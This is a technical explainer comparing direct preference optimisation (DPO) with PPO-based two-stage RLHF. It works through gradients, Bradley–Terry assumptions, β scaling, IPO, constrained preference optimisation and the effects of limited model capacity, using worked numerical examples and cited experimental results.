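| Weight on a response | Its penalised reward minus a baseline | ±β times the probability of the wrong verdict |
| Source of the weight | Reward model, reference model and value network | Policy and reference model |
| Condition at the optimum | Every response has the same penalised reward | Verdicts for and against each response balance |

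In the three-response example, the two methods initially move the policy in different directions. Suppose a softmax function computes the policy's probabilities from one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and training starts from the reference model. The average reward is 1.1, so A, B and C have advantages of −0.1, 0.9 and −1.1. The policy gradient for each logit is the response's advantage multiplied by its probability, which gives −0.05, +0.27 and −0.22. It lowers A's logit slightly because A's reward is below average.

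With equal numbers of A–B, A–C and B–C comparisons, DPO instead raises B's logit and lowers C's by the same amount. A's logit does not move at first, because A loses to B as often as it beats C. If the dataset contained ten times as many A–C pairs, the first update would mainly raise A. The DPO gradient depends on how often each response appears in the data, whereas the policy gradient depends on how often the policy produces it. Both methods still end at probabilities of 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05 for A, B and C when β = 1, provided the verdicts follow Bradley–Terry proportions and the policy can represent any distribution.

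In the example, every response has a penalised reward of β log Z, or 1.33, at the optimum, so every advantage is zero. Rafailov and colleagues interpret β log Z as a kind of value function for the reference model. PPO estimates its baseline with a value network, but DPO needs no baseline because β log Z cancels in the difference between the two responses' rewards in each pair.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-off between the two kinds of update. PPO and GRPO optimise the expected reward directly but estimate its gradient from noisy samples. DPO can compute the relation between two given responses without sampling noise, whichever model wrote them, but reducing its loss is not guaranteed to increase the expected reward. The pairwise gradient can widen the gap between two responses while making both less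 likely and shifting their probability to responses outside the dataset.

### What DPO removes from two-stage RLHF

DPO removes the separate reward network, the value network and the sampling loop. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), it keeps two models in memory, while two-stage RLHF with PPO keeps four. Of DPO's two models, only the policy changes during training. Since the preference pairs are fixed, a developer can calculate the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and unload that model.

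DPO also includes the KL penalty's effect through the log-ratios in its loss, rather than calculating the penalty separately. This assumes that the trained policy is close to the optimum described in the derivation. DPO never measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the policy's own outputs.

DPO still has to learn a reward from the same limited and noisy preference judgements, but it has to represent that reward with the policy's own parameters. Accordingly, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) found in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* that DPO's statistical error depends on the number of dimensions of the policy, while the error of two-stage RLHF depends on the number of dimensions of the reward model.

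An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can differ in accuracy even when they are trained on the same pairs. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same comparisons of summaries, in the same order and with the same learning rate and batch size. They then tested how often each predicted which summary people preferred in new pairs. The explicit models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters were correct about 63%, 67% and 69% of the time, respectively. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate at all three sizes and with all four random seeds.

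Huang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the gap in accuracy. An explicit reward model can change its score greatly by adjusting its final layer, whereas a DPO model has to shift the probabilities of many tokens to produce the same change. The reward-model loss applies only at the last token of a response, while the DPO loss involves all of them. DPO also has the factor β, which they set to 0.05. They measured the gap under one set of training settings and did not test these explanations separately, so its cause remains uncertain.

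### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. In the first task, a model based on GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success without human judges. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs in each group, for a total of 150,000.

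The researchers compared DPO, PPO and simpler methods in 22 training runs with different strengths of regularisation, and plotted the true reward against the KL divergence from the reference model. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence. The PPO baseline was reasonable. They trained its reward model, which also started from GPT-2 Large, for three passes over the preference pairs and kept the version with the best validation accuracy. PPO used batches of 1,024 samples.

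The researchers also gave PPO the classifier's own score, which removed any error in the reward model, and DPO still did better. The closed-form solution to the KL-regularised objective has the highest reward that any policy can attain at its level of divergence, so no method could outperform a PPO run that had fully converged on the true reward. PPO therefore had not reached the maximum of its own objective. The result is evidence that DPO was easier to optimise on this task, but it is not evidence against the objective that the two methods share.

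For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on human comparisons from an earlier project. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries with human-written ones, and preferred DPO's about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. Both methods did best at a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. Higher temperatures make the choice of tokens more random. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate fell to about that of the original GPT-J model, while DPO's was much steadier.

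In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked simply which summary was better, and 54% of the time when the instructions also mentioned conciseness. DPO's advantage on this task was therefore small. It was larger on news articles, which neither model had been trained on. There, GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries over human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO's.

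The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on a dataset of 170,000 conversations with an AI assistant. They tried a publicly available 6-billion-parameter model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the untuned Pythia. As a rough substitute, they had a model generate 128 answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or exceeded this method with far less computation, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred answers in the dataset.

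Later results suggest that stronger PPO baselines were possible. On the Reddit task, Huang and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO, and GPT-3.5 preferred its summaries to the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 57% in the DPO paper, which used a different base model and judge. Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on the dialogue dataset, using the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

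Xu and colleagues also measured how much PPO depends on its settings. Before reinforcement learning, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%. When they normalised the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy, PPO raised the rate from 38.6% to 44.4%.

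## What each method assumes about the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. PPO makes no assumption about preferences because it trains on scores rather than comparisons. Two-stage RLHF relies on Bradley–Terry when fitting the reward model but not when training the policy.

### Rewards that PPO can use

PPO needs a finite score for every output the policy samples. The score enters the policy gradient only as a multiplier, so the function that produces it need not be differentiable. The score may come from a reward model trained on preference pairs, a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code against tests, or a rubric. A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader (often another language model) marks separately and combines into a total. The differences between scores do not have to predict how often judges prefer one output to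 another.

The scale of the scores still matters, because the best policy depends on the reward divided by β. Suppose a program gives 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and the reference model is correct 1% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Its accuracy is 2.7% at β = 1 and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

To use the same program with DPO, a developer has to turn its scores into pairs in which the correct answer is always preferred to the wrong one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong answer would be preferred 27% of the time if the reward gap were 1. DPO on these pairs therefore has a different optimum from PPO on the original scores.

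### Bradley–Terry and the role of β

| | PPO with a given reward | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A score for any sampled output | Preference pairs | Preference pairs |
| Preference model | None | Bradley–Terry, in the reward-model loss | Bradley–Terry, in the policy loss |
| Where β enters | Policy training | Policy training | The only stage of training |
| To try another β | Rerun PPO | Rerun PPO with the same reward model | Train again on the pairs |

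In two-stage RLHF, developers fit a reward model under the Bradley–Terry assumption and can inspect it before they train a policy on it. They can test the model on new comparisons, rescale its scores or add a penalty computed by a program. DPO has no separate reward-model stage where they could make these checks and changes.

β also does more in DPO than set the price of divergence. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, separates the weight on the KL penalty, λ, from the noise in the judges' verdicts, s. If judges prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / s), the coefficient in the DPO loss is

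β = λ / s.

The usual derivation sets s to 1. A β of 0.1 could describe a penalty of 0.1 with s = 1, or a penalty of 0.2 with judges twice as noisy (s = 2). Both cases fit the preference pairs equally well, because the pairs determine rewards only in units of the noise. A reward model fitted to the same pairs has the same ambiguity.

β's effect on training speed is specific to DPO. When training starts, the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probability gap between the two responses has magnitude β/2 for every pair. With plain gradient descent, dividing β by ten initially slows the policy as much as dividing the learning rate by ten. A smaller β moves the optimum further from the reference model but also shortens the steps towards that optimum. Adaptive optimisers such as AdamW rescale their steps, which offsets much of this slowdown unless β is very small.

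### Unanimous preferences

Let h be the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two responses in a pair:

h = log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)].

If every judge prefers y⁺, the DPO loss on the pair is log(1 + e^(−βh)). The loss keeps falling as the gap h grows, so no finite h minimises it. At β = 0.1, the loss is 0.31 for a gap of 10 and 0.007 for a gap of 50. At β = 1, the loss for a gap of 10 is only 0.00005, but a larger gap would still reduce it.

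Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite difference in reward. No finite penalty can outweigh that difference, so the optimal policy never produces the losing response, whatever the value of β. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) also notes that deterministic preferences are possible only if the underlying reward is unbounded.

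Small samples of verdicts are often unanimous even when judges disagree. If 80% of judges prefer one response, three independent verdicts will all favour it 51% of the time, and a single verdict is always unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a toy policy with three possible outputs on one comparison of each pair. The first output beat both others, and the second beat the third. DPO moved essentially all the probability to the first output at every β they tried. They consider the reverse case more common in real data, where an output appears once or twice and never wins, so DPO pushes its probability towards zero.

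The reward-model loss has the same flaw, since for a unanimous pair it also approaches its minimum only as the reward gap goes to infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits. If training ends with a reward gap of 4, the reward model predicts a 98% chance of the recorded preference. PPO's optimum then multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 55 at β = 1, but by only 1.5 at β = 10. A DPO run that stopped at the same predicted probability would produce the same odds, so early stopping can partly substitute for an underfitted reward model.

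Where a DPO run stops therefore matters a great deal, and β affects that too. Kruzhilov models training as ending when the gradient for a pair falls below a tolerance t, which gives a final gap of

h = (1/β) log(β/t − 1)

for β greater than 2t. Below that value, the gradient is too weak from the start and the policy hardly moves. With t = 0.0006, close to the value Kruzhilov fitted, the predicted gap is 424 at β = 0.002, 275 at β = 0.01 and 51 at β = 0.1.

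In measurements on the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained with plain gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 and 0.54 at β = 0.01, but it stayed close to zero at the smallest values of β. Developers who lower β to let the policy move further may therefore get the opposite result if they keep the same learning rate.

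### Identity preference optimisation

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) as a remedy. It replaces the Bradley–Terry reward with an output's win rate, the chance that a judge prefers it to an output drawn from a fixed distribution μ. The objective is

E[P(y beats y′ | x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from the policy and y′ from μ. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some force. The name refers to the identity function: IPO uses the preference probability itself, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward corresponds to its log-odds. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 88% to 95% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 73%.

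PPO could optimise this objective with the win rate as its reward. To avoid the cost of estimating win rates and sampling, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived an offline loss for preference pairs:

L_IPO(π) = E[(h − 1/(2β))²].

The loss is lowest when the gap equals 1/(2β), which is 0.5 at β = 1 and 5 at β = 0.1. Widening the gap beyond this target raises the loss again. If a fraction p of judges prefer y⁺ and the rest prefer y⁻, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2β) for IPO and log[p/(1 − p)]/β for DPO. The values at β = 1 are:

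| Judges who prefer y⁺ | Best gap for DPO | Best gap for IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 |

At the same β, IPO pulls the policy much more strongly towards the reference model than DPO does. In the three-response example at β = 1, with μ equal to the reference model, IPO's optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, while DPO's gives 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. IPO also lacks DPO's link to PPO on a Bradley–Terry reward, because it maximises a different quantity.

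The best evidence for IPO concerns stability. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used Gemini 1.0 Ultra to compare its summaries with the starting model's. Under DPO, summary quality peaked at about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. Under a squared loss of the IPO type, it improved at a similar rate and then held steady. By the end of training, the average gap was about 73 under DPO and 4.7 under the squared loss.

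Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the curvature of the loss. They prove a bound on the distance between the trained policy and the best one, and the bound loosens as the loss becomes flatter. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, while DPO's logistic loss flattens out at large gaps. They estimated the curvature at the end of training to be 2.0 for the squared loss and 0.0007 for DPO.

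Results on chatbot benchmarks are less favourable to IPO. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ten preference methods and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The length-adjusted win rate was 20.4% with IPO and 25.1% with DPO. On the harder Arena-Hard test, the win rates were 26.9% and 28.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. IPO appears to make long training runs safer, but there is no consistent evidence that it produces better models than a DPO run stopped at the right time.

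Two theoretical objections may help to explain the mixed results. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO uses the same target for every labelled pair, which is too high when the responses are nearly equal in quality and too low when one is far better. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO's loss, like DPO's, limits only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities, so both probabilities can still drift far from the reference model's.

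### Intransitive preferences and disagreeing judges

Giving each output a single reward implies a ranking, but a group's preferences do not always form one. Suppose one judge ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts that each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison. Two-stage RLHF and DPO then leave the reference model unchanged. So does IPO, because each response wins half its comparisons on average.

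The Bradley–Terry fit can also go wrong when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. If A wins 55% of the time against each and B beats C 73% of the time, then with C's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.52 for A and 0.63 for B. B ranks above A because, when each pair appears equally often, the fit ranks responses by their total share of wins, and B's large victory over C outweighs its narrow defeat by A.

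When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, DPO and two-stage RLHF can make the same error. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proved that the two methods' solutions still correspond in this case, provided that a finite best-fitting reward exists. Both methods then optimise that reward, which may misrepresent the judges' preferences.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also tested DPO and IPO on four outputs. The first three beat one another in a cycle, and the fourth beat each of them 75% of the time. At a KL weight of 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth output, while DPO favoured the first, which beat the second 99% of the time. The DPO loss alone cannot explain this choice, because if all pairs appear equally often, the fourth output has the largest share of wins and the exact DPO solution also ranks it first. DPO's choice probably reflects the sampled data or incomplete training.

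Unless the data identify the judges or record how strongly they feel, neither DPO nor two-stage RLHF can distinguish a divided population from one that shares a weak preference, or allow for a minority with much stronger feelings. This is true even with only two responses. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over judges, and that average is the same whether 60% of judges always choose A and 40% always choose B, or every judge chooses A 60% of the time. Both cases give a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, and DPO and two-stage RLHF produce the same policy for both.

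One response to cycles is to seek a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-judge example, giving each response a probability of one third achieves this. Agarwal and colleagues cite a proof by Swamy and colleagues that offline losses such as DPO's cannot, in general, reach such a policy. PPO with a fixed reward does not solve the problem either, because an output's value depends on which outputs it is compared with. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), an online version of IPO is equivalent to Nash-MD, a method designed to find these equilibria.

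### When the reference model disagrees with the judges

Yang and colleagues raise a different objection to the equivalence. They argue that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the reference model does not disfavour the preferred response too strongly. For every pair, they require

log [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] > −[r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β.

The condition comes from the formula for the best policy, which implies that

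log [π*(y⁺ | x) / π*(y⁻ | x)] = log [π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] + [r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)] / β.

If the inequality fails, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the best policy does not rank the preferred response first. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO then optimises a "fundamentally different" objective from RLHF's.

A numerical example illustrates this conclusion. Suppose the reference log-ratio is −3, so the reference model produces the rejected response about 20 times as often as the preferred one. If the reward gap is 1 and β is 0.5, the inequality fails because −3 is less than −2. The optimal policy for RLHF has a log-ratio of −3 + 1/0.5 = −1, so it still produces the rejected response about 2.7 times as often as the preferred one.

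For DPO, the answer depends on the labels. If they follow Bradley–Terry frequencies, 73% favour the better response and 27% the other. The table gives the average DPO loss for these labels and for labels that all favour the better response.

| Policy's log-ratio | Loss with Bradley–Terry labels | Loss with one-sided labels |
|---|---|---|
| −3 (reference model) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −1 (RLHF optimum) | 0.58 | 0.31 |
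| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.09 | 0.02 |

With Bradley–Terry labels and unlimited data, the DPO loss is lowest at a log-ratio of −1, which is exactly the RLHF optimum. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that, with enough data, the loss on a pair has a unique minimum where the policy's implied preference probability equals the true one. Here, that condition is σ(0.5 × (log-ratio + 3)) = σ(1), whose only solution is −1, and the calculation does not depend on the solution's sign.

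Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid for either sign, and they give the same formula for the optimal log-ratio under both methods. To prove that the condition is necessary, they start from the RLHF optimum, make y⁺ slightly more likely, and find that the DPO loss falls. This step counts only comparisons in which y⁺ was preferred. It would work equally well if the reference model already favoured y⁺, so it does not depend on the inequality. To prove that the condition is sufficient, they assume Bradley–Terry frequencies.

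Developers can use the inequality to tell when the goal shared by both methods leaves the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. If that is unacceptable, they can improve the reference model or lower β. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the optimal log-ratio in the example to +1. But a negative log-ratio is not always a fault, because a good long answer can be far less likely than a poor short one.

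Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reference log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average reward gap was only 0.02, or 0.20 after dividing by β. At a gap of 0.02, a Bradley–Terry judge would choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time, so the scores may have been on a smaller scale than Bradley–Terry rewards. If so, the true violation rate would be lower.

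One-sided labels are common in practice because many pairs have a single verdict. With these labels, the last column of the table has no minimum, so continued DPO training would carry the policy past −1 and eventually past 0. This is the same problem as with unanimous preferences, and it arises whether or not the inequality holds. A perfectly fitted reward model would also give an infinite reward gap on such data, so the two methods differ here only when developers regularise or stop them differently.

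DPO can still be slow when the reference model gives preferred responses a much lower probability than rejected ones. In the example, the logistic factor in the gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.18 by the time the log-ratio reaches zero. For a pair with a reference log-ratio of −47 at β = 0.1, it would fall to 0.009. Training may well end before such a pair's log-ratio reaches zero, and Yang and colleagues found that many pairs' log-ratios stayed below zero in their DPO runs.

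### Constrained preference optimisation

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO). They add a third term to the KL-regularised objective, γ times the average log-ratio of preferred to rejected responses. The resulting loss is

L_CPO(π) = −E[log σ(βh − γ [1/π₀(y⁺ | x) + 1/π₀(y⁻ | x)])].

The subtracted quantity is a margin the policy has to overcome, and it is largest when the reference model assigns both responses low probability. At γ = 0 the loss equals DPO's. Whole responses have such small probabilities that their reciprocals would be enormous, so a practical version would need to rescale them, for instance by length. CPO gives the policy a new goal, in which ranking the labelled winner first has value beyond its reward, rather than restoring an equivalence that DPO had lost.

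That goal may still be useful. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, against DPO's 25.1%, and on Arena-Hard it scored 32.6% against 28.9%. The difference was much larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference model by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs with each method. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were then 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, while CPO's were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. These results support adding a margin when the reference model is poor, but the experiment does not test whether DPO departs from RLHF, because it included no policy trained with PPO from the same damaged models.

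## When limited model capacity makes the two methods disagree

The derivation of DPO assumes a policy with unlimited capacity, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can represent only some distributions. A reward or policy is realisable if some setting of the model's parameters represents it exactly. If the true reward or the best policy is not realisable, the model is misspecified, and more data or longer training cannot remove the error. Two-stage RLHF and DPO can then produce different policies, even with unlimited preference pairs that follow the Bradley–Terry model.

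### Where the methods still agree

Limited capacity does not always make the two methods disagree. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the methods return the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and both optimisations are exact.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference model. It sets β to 1 and replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how random the policy's outputs are. Any policy π then defines a reward, log π(y | x). The theorem assumes that the reward model can express all the rewards that the network's policies define in this way, and no others.

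The proof is short. Let π̂ be the policy whose log-probabilities fit the preference pairs best. The reward model has the same functions to choose from, so its best fit is r̂ = log π̂. The second stage of RLHF then maximises

E[log π̂(y | x)] + entropy of π = −KL(π ‖ π̂),

which is highest when π equals π̂. Reinforcement learning therefore recovers the policy that direct fitting would have found. The argument works for any number of pairs, because both methods learn from the same ones.

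The second theorem brings back the reference model, which turns direct fitting into DPO. It also assumes that the network can represent the policies that would fit the pairs best, with and without the reference model, if its capacity were unlimited. This is needed because DPO's implicit reward at β = 1 is log(π/π₀) rather than log π, and a network that can express every reward of one kind may not be able to express every reward of the other.

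*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by requiring the reward model to match the implicit rewards β log(π/π₀) themselves. The second stage then maximises −β KL(π ‖ π̂), where π̂ is now DPO's solution. Under this condition the two methods agree even if neither the true reward nor the best policy is realisable.

### One projection or two

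Swamy and colleagues describe both methods as projections, where projecting a point onto a set means finding the member of the set closest to that point. DPO uses one projection, from the preference data onto the policies that the network can represent. Two-stage RLHF uses two. It first projects the data onto the available reward models, then projects the best policy for the fitted reward, π*, onto the network's policies.

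The projections measure closeness differently. Fitting the preference data minimises the KL divergence of the model's predictions from the data, KL(data ‖ model), which averages over the preferences in the dataset. Policy optimisation minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own responses. This divergence comes from rewriting the KL-regularised objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

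If the policy and reward model have matching capacity, the network can represent π* exactly and the second projection changes nothing. Otherwise, the trained policy must differ from π*. DPO results in the errors that harm its predictions of the recorded preferences least, while policy optimisation results in those that reduce the KL-regularised objective least.

Training a reward model first cannot add information about human preferences, and it may lose some. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, this two-stage method still did better than direct optimisation, which they attribute to reward models being easier to learn from limited data.

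### Which model is too weak

Shi and colleagues isolate the effect of capacity by assuming exact optimisation, unlimited preference pairs and labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They score each resulting policy on the KL-regularised objective, using the true reward.

One of their examples has three responses with rewards 1, 1 and 0, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The restricted policy has one adjustable number, θ, and produces the responses with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can favour response 1 or response 2, but it cannot raise both equally relative to response 3. The restricted reward model has the same limitation because it always scores response 3 halfway between the other two. At β = 0.1, the methods score as follows.

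| Restricted model | Two-stage RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Policy only | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Reward model only | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Both | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The reference model also scores 0.667, so training brought no improvement in the four entries with that score. When only the policy is restricted, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and moves θ to 10 or −10, which gives almost all the probability to one of the two good responses. DPO stays at θ = 0 for every value of β, because raising θ improves its prediction for the pair of responses 1 and 3 but worsens it for the pair 2 and 3, and creates a false preference between responses 1 and 2. Two-stage RLHF also stays at θ = 0 when β is above about one third, because the penalty outweighs the gain from avoiding response 3.

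If only the reward model is restricted, its best fit gives all three responses the same score. The second stage then leaves the policy at the reference model, while DPO's unrestricted policy reaches the exact optimum.

The first three rows illustrate general results. If the reward model is exact, two-stage RLHF finds the best policy that the network can represent, so DPO can at most equal it. If the policy network can represent the optimal policy, DPO finds it, so RLHF can at most equal DPO. When both models are too weak, the methods perform equally well if the two models can express the same rewards. If one model can express more rewards than the other, either method can perform better.

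Some of the examples behind this last result are rather artificial. In one, the reward model can express only a single reward, which wrongly favours response 1 over response 2. Two-stage RLHF scores 0.729 with it, against 0.667 for DPO, because the mistaken preference happens to shift probability away from response 3. DPO could have learned the same reward, but another fitted the preference pairs better. Shi and colleagues suggest that better reward learning gives better policies, but this example shows that "better" cannot simply mean more accurate on the preference pairs.

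In another of their examples, DPO performs better even though the reward model can express more than the policy. The margin is only about 0.000005, so the example shows that this can happen mathematically but gives no practical reason to prefer DPO.

Training DPO on fresh samples from the current policy does not reliably help. Shi and colleagues changed the rewards to 12, 12 and 0, set β to 1 and limited θ to between −2 and 2. DPO stayed at θ = 0, where it scored 8, even with a sampling scheme designed to make it follow the RLHF objective. The best available policy scores 9.9. Fresh samples change how often each pair appears, but the loss still penalises any difference in implicit reward between two equally good responses.

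With rewards of 24, 12 and 0, fresh samples do help. Ordinary DPO stops at θ ≈ 0.76 and scores 15.6. The online version moves to θ = 2 and scores 20.3, because comparisons between responses 2 and 3 become rare as the policy shifts towards response 1. Two-stage RLHF would also score 15.6 if its reward model had the same limitation, so online DPO can outperform both methods.

### Why the policy has the harder task

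Shi and colleagues argue that for language models, a policy is more likely to be too weak than a reward model of the same size. The reward model only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to choose each token before the rest of the response exists, so its probabilities must reflect all the ways the response could continue.

They express this with a token-level function q. For the last token of a response, q is the reward. For an earlier token, it is

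q = β log E[exp(q of the next token / β)],

where the average is over next tokens drawn from the reference model. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by exp(q/β) and rescales the results.

Suppose a first token can lead to a good ending with a reward of 2 or a bad one with a reward of 0, and let β be 1. If the reference model writes the good ending 10% of the time, q is log(0.9 + 0.1e²) ≈ 0.49. If it writes the good ending half the time, q is about 1.43. The reward model has to learn the same rewards in both cases, but the policy has to learn a different value of q, so a simple reward can lead to a complicated best policy.

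This may help explain why small reward models often work acceptably. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of up to 175 billion parameters. But the argument does not show that a reward model of that size is good enough, and a small one trained on narrow data could still put RLHF at a disadvantage.

### Tests on GPT-2 Large

Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that marks separately which of two answers is better and which is safer. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,000 question-and-answer examples. An existing reward model for harmlessness, also based on GPT-2 Large, served as the true reward. They then trained the policies on 10,000 prompts, evaluated them on another 2,000, and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

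The researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its output layer. For the condition with a perfect reward model, they used the true reward.

| Reward model | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | All layers trained | RLHF gained a clear advantage as the rewards were scaled up |
| Exact | First half frozen | RLHF did better |
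| Weak | All layers trained | DPO did better |
| Weak | First half frozen | DPO did better |

The first row is consistent with the theorem that both methods have the same optimum when neither model is restricted. Shi and colleagues showed that, with suitable sampling, online DPO's loss approximates the RLHF objective, and that the approximation gets worse as rewards grow. When they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, the gap widened as predicted. The gap reflects how training proceeds rather than which policies the network can represent.

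In the last row, theory allows either method to win. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's advantage to how weak their reward model was.

These tests compare the two objectives more directly than they compare DPO with PPO. The DPO runs were online, and the RLHF runs used a regression loss on pairs of sampled responses, which the researchers chose for stability. The weak reward model was trained on the dataset's safety labels, while DPO received preference probabilities calculated from the true reward. Some of DPO's advantage in the last two rows may therefore come from better labels rather than the reward model's limited capacity.

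Shi and colleagues also cite the film-review experiment in the original DPO paper as a case where DPO beat PPO because the reward model was weak. That explanation is incomplete, because DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### How the mix of comparisons changes DPO's solution

In the symmetric example above, DPO leaves the policy unchanged. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) found in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also make the policy worse than the reference model, depending on which responses the judges compare most often.

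Their analysis starts from the DPO loss with unlimited data. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of comparisons between responses i and j, p*ᵢⱼ the true chance that a judge prefers i, and pᵢⱼ the chance that the policy's implicit reward predicts. Up to a constant, the DPO loss is

Σ nᵢⱼ KL(p*ᵢⱼ ‖ pᵢⱼ),

where each KL divergence compares two probabilities for a single verdict. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the implicit rewards that the policy can express, and weights each pair by how often it appears. If the true reward is among them, every term can be zero and the weights have no effect. If it is not, reducing the error on one pair increases the error on another, and the weights decide which pair the policy fits.

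Gopalan and colleagues' example uses the same restricted policy, with probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, and starts from θ = 0. Response 2 has the highest reward, 3, while responses 1 and 3 have rewards of 2 and 1. The reference model's expected reward is 2.

The implicit reward of response 1 exceeds that of response 3 by βθ, and the true reward gap is 1. If nearly all comparisons are between these two responses, DPO sets βθ close to 1, so θ is about 0.1 when β = 10. The policy then correctly favours response 1 over response 3, but the change in θ also makes response 2 the least likely of the three. Expected reward falls to about 1.97.

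| Training at β = 10 | θ | Expected reward | KL-regularised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| DPO, only responses 1 and 3 compared | 0.100 | 1.968 | 1.935 |
| DPO, only responses 2 and 3 compared | −0.200 | 2.073 | 1.941 |
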